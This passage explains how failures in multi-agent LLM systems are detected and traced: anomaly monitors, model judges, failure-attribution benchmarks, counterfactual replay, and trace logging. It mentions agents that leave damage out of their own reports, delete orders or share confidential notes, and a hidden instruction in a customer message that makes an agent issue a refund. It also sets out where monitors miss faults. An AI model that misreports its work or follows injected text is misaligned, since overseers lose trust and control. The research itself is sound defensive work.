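Such a check is very accurate when somebody can specify the right result in advance, but that is seldom possible for a task like explaining a fall in sales. It also covers only the records it compares. Comparing June's report with the database would not have revealed the deleted orders, but comparing the order table before and after the run would have. Neither comparison would reveal that one agent had shown another a confidential note.

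An agent's own report takes almost no effort to collect, but it is the weakest of these signals. Kraishan's agents missed many wrong values that looked plausible and reported problems in some sound runs. The agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment often left damage out of their reports. A person reading the output found most of the failures in Wu's assistant.

### Monitoring the trace

A monitor can also look for runs that differ from normal ones, without knowing the right answer. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on more than 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications. The network learned to compress and reconstruct measurements such as running time and the number of tool calls, along with a numerical summary of what the agents wrote. The monitor raises an alarm when the network reconstructs a new run badly, because this means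 the run is unlike those it learned from.

Solomon and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o as a judge of the agents' inputs and outputs. Half of the test runs contained a fault:

| Fault | Monitor: faults caught | Monitor: false alarms | Judge: faults caught | Judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes up an answer | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| The model gives a biased answer | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
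| Malicious text in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious text on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False material in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The monitor did best with the malicious web page, which made runs visibly longer by sending agents to one address after another. It did worst with false material in the database, where it raised alarms slightly more often for normal runs than for faulty ones. An agent that reads a false document can take the same number of steps as one that reads a true document. The sales team's April run would probably have passed too, since it is normal for a query to return 1,000 rows and for a report to be fluent.

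On average, the monitor classified 75.0% of runs correctly, caught 76.8% of the faults and raised false alarms on 26.7% of normal runs. False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because most real runs are normal. If 1 run in 100 is faulty, the monitor would catch about 77 of the 100 faults in 10,000 runs and raise about 2,640 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. Having a model review each alarm reduced false alarms by about 60%, which would still leave more than 1,000.

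The monitor needs only a fraction of a second per run, so a company can use it on every run and save slower checks for the ones it flags. But the company has to retrain it after some changes, such as replacing a tool. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes OAT, a later method with the same basic limit. OAT learns how successful runs unfold and flags departures from that pattern. It can detect that a run is unusual, but its training includes no examples of failed runs.

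### Models as judges

A model judge can assess the meaning of a trace, so it recognises biased answers better than the monitor does. It has trouble with errors in fluent text. In Solomon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught only 21% of the made-up answers, and only 28% with search tools. It also flagged 87% of the normal runs of the web-page application, so its 97% detection rate there is weak evidence that it can tell failures from normal runs.

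Conspicuous words can mislead a model that is judging which step caused a failure. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie et al., 2025) describes a system that had to find a number in a university paper. It failed because an agent searched the web with a poor description and got the wrong results, but this step looked like any other search. The model judge blamed a later step, in which another agent tried to open a file, because that step contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

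Judges also miss failures that don't show up in the text they receive. In some of *MAESTRO*'s runs, an agent found the right answer but another agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that reads only the answer and the conversation may call such a run a success. Different judges given the same answers and definitions often agreed on whether a run had failed but not on the type of failure.

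Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tested how well language-model judges identify the 14 MAST failure modes in 851 traces. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding each type of failure without reporting it where it is absent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 and a cheaper model 0.173. The scores rose to 0.399 and 0.350 when the researchers told the judges how each system's agents communicate and which failures are typical of that arrangement. Errors in the MAST labels may explain part of the remaining gap to a perfect score, since a language model assigned most of them.

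### Naming the agent and the step

Once somebody knows that a run failed, they need to find out where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution: given the trace of a failed run, name the agent responsible and the decisive step. The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now imagine correcting what agent *i* did at step *t* and letting the later steps follow from the correction, which gives a new run τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The step is decisive if

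*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In April's run, that would be the gatherer's query. Correcting the analyst's calculation could not have helped, because it was right for the rows the analyst received.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it, from 184 failure logs produced by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The highest accuracy among the tested methods was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Agents usually act several times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can therefore name the right agent but the wrong step.

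Later methods add structure to the search:

- FAMAS, from Ge and colleagues, runs the failed task again several times and looks for actions that keep recurring in the failures.
- CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, divides the log into subtasks and maps which step used which result. It then works backwards from the failure and rules out steps that only passed an earlier error on, as well as errors that a later step repaired.
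- TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, has 220 failed traces that include everything each agent received. Its strongest method without replay is an agent that looks things up in the trace as it needs them.

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' best prompts | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
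| FAMAS | Who&When | | 29.4% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, automatically built teams | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, hand-built team | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Agent reading the full trace | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that identifies the agent responsible for a failure in 72.3% of cases and the responsible step in 50.0%. Without its filter for irrelevant material, the method's step accuracy is 8.1 points lower. Better models alone have helped less. In *ReCast* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna went through the traces step by step and found the right step in only 16 to 32% of cases across Who&When and TraceElephant.

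Early errors are especially hard to find. For the hand-built team in TraceElephant, methods found the faulty step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and in 52% when it fell in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, when many other steps also look suspicious.

### Whether a failure has one decisive step

These scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) disputes this. Three experts separately reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Some disagreements were about strategy. An expert who thought the agents should search the web first blamed a different step from one who thought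 it reasonable to begin by writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested. They had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the steps that experts had marked. For hand-built teams, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. But this is an easier test, since a model gets some credit for any step that even one expert marked. Experts also disagree more when they can mark as many steps as they like than when they are asked for the most important one.

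The benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Suppose the sales team had a reviewer who was supposed to compare April's total with the database but forgot. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the gatherer's query is still the decisive step because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the report right. Under TraceElephant's definition, the decisive step is the reviewer's missed check, because the report could still have been corrected until then. Both answers are useful, since the company should fix the query and find out why the reviewer missed the check.

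According to *DeFA* (2026), some traces in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the Who&When benchmark, also have more than one acceptable answer. A short list of places where a change would help is probably more useful to someone repairing a system than a single answer.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

The definition of a decisive step describes an experiment, but most methods only estimate its result from the trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund looks like the cause, but it only carries out a decision the agent had already made.

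Counting labels over many traces does not solve this. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined how malicious text reached agents in a set of simulated attacks. It arrived in a reply from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered it that way, so the first figure does not show that such replies are especially dangerous.

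Replay tests the claim directly. For April, an engineer would restore the system to the moment before the gatherer's query, replace the query with one that fetches every row, and let the agents continue. If the new report gives 540,000 euros, the incomplete query was a cause of the error.

The agents might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis therefore compare each replay with a placebo, in which the agent's original action is repeated from the same point. They continue the run five times with the new action and five times with the old one:

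causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one benchmark, 13 models received the traces of 62 failed runs, and each model could change one action per run. The highest score, by Grok 4.7, was 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and five of the runs could not be repaired by any model. The benchmark includes only failures that recurred on at least one of two retries, so it provides little evidence about occasional ones.

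A successful repair does not prove that the changed step was the original mistake. In April, making the analyst count the orders in the database before calculating might also have corrected the report. Replay can confirm that both changes work, but people still have to decide which one to make.

Replay can also reveal that a benchmark has an easy shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67 to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. For failures whose decisive step replay could confirm, the same strategy was close to chance. When Canale and Soulis restricted a strong model to changing only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

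They also had five models supervise runs as they happened. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A model diagnosing a failure already knows that the run failed, which is a large hint that a supervisor doesn't have. Companies should therefore test a monitor on live runs rather than rely on how well the model explains past failures.

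Replay can separate causes that are mixed together in an ordinary trace. In an experiment described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the project was reset to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. This suggests that damaged files cause some of the streaks of errors in long tasks. In another experiment, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought.

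All this depends on restoring the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same state all behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, nor would comparing final outcomes, which were the same throughout.

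Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history should report how closely a restored, unedited run matches the original. Canale and Soulis do part of this by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result is identical before they change anything. This works because their simulated shop, unlike a live website, always responds the same way. A model run by an outside provider may also answer differently each time, so outside a simulation engineers would have to compare repeated runs with and without the change.

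### What a trace has to record

Many systems record only what each agent wrote. Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, found that developers could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When logs because those logs omit what the agents received. When they removed the inputs and the system description from TraceElephant's own traces, accuracy in identifying the failing step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. Letting the tracing method rerun parts of the task raised its step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than complete records provided.

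For diagnosis and replay, a trace should contain:

- the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the version of the system's code;
- for every step, the agent's name, the full text it received and what it produced;
- for every tool call, the arguments, the raw result and the status, including whether the tool cut the result short;
- every retry and the reason for it;
- the state of files and databases, and of any random process that affects the run.

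A failure like the one in June also requires a record of which login the agent used and which request authorised the action.

The record of the tool call for April would reveal the source of the error, because it would show that the query returned exactly 1,000 rows, the tool's maximum. If the company had kept only the agents' messages, the first sign of trouble would be the 18% fall the analyst reported, and an engineer might spend a day looking for a mistake in a correct calculation.

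Complete traces also contain whatever private data the agents handled, so the company would have to restrict access to them as carefully as access to the notes column.
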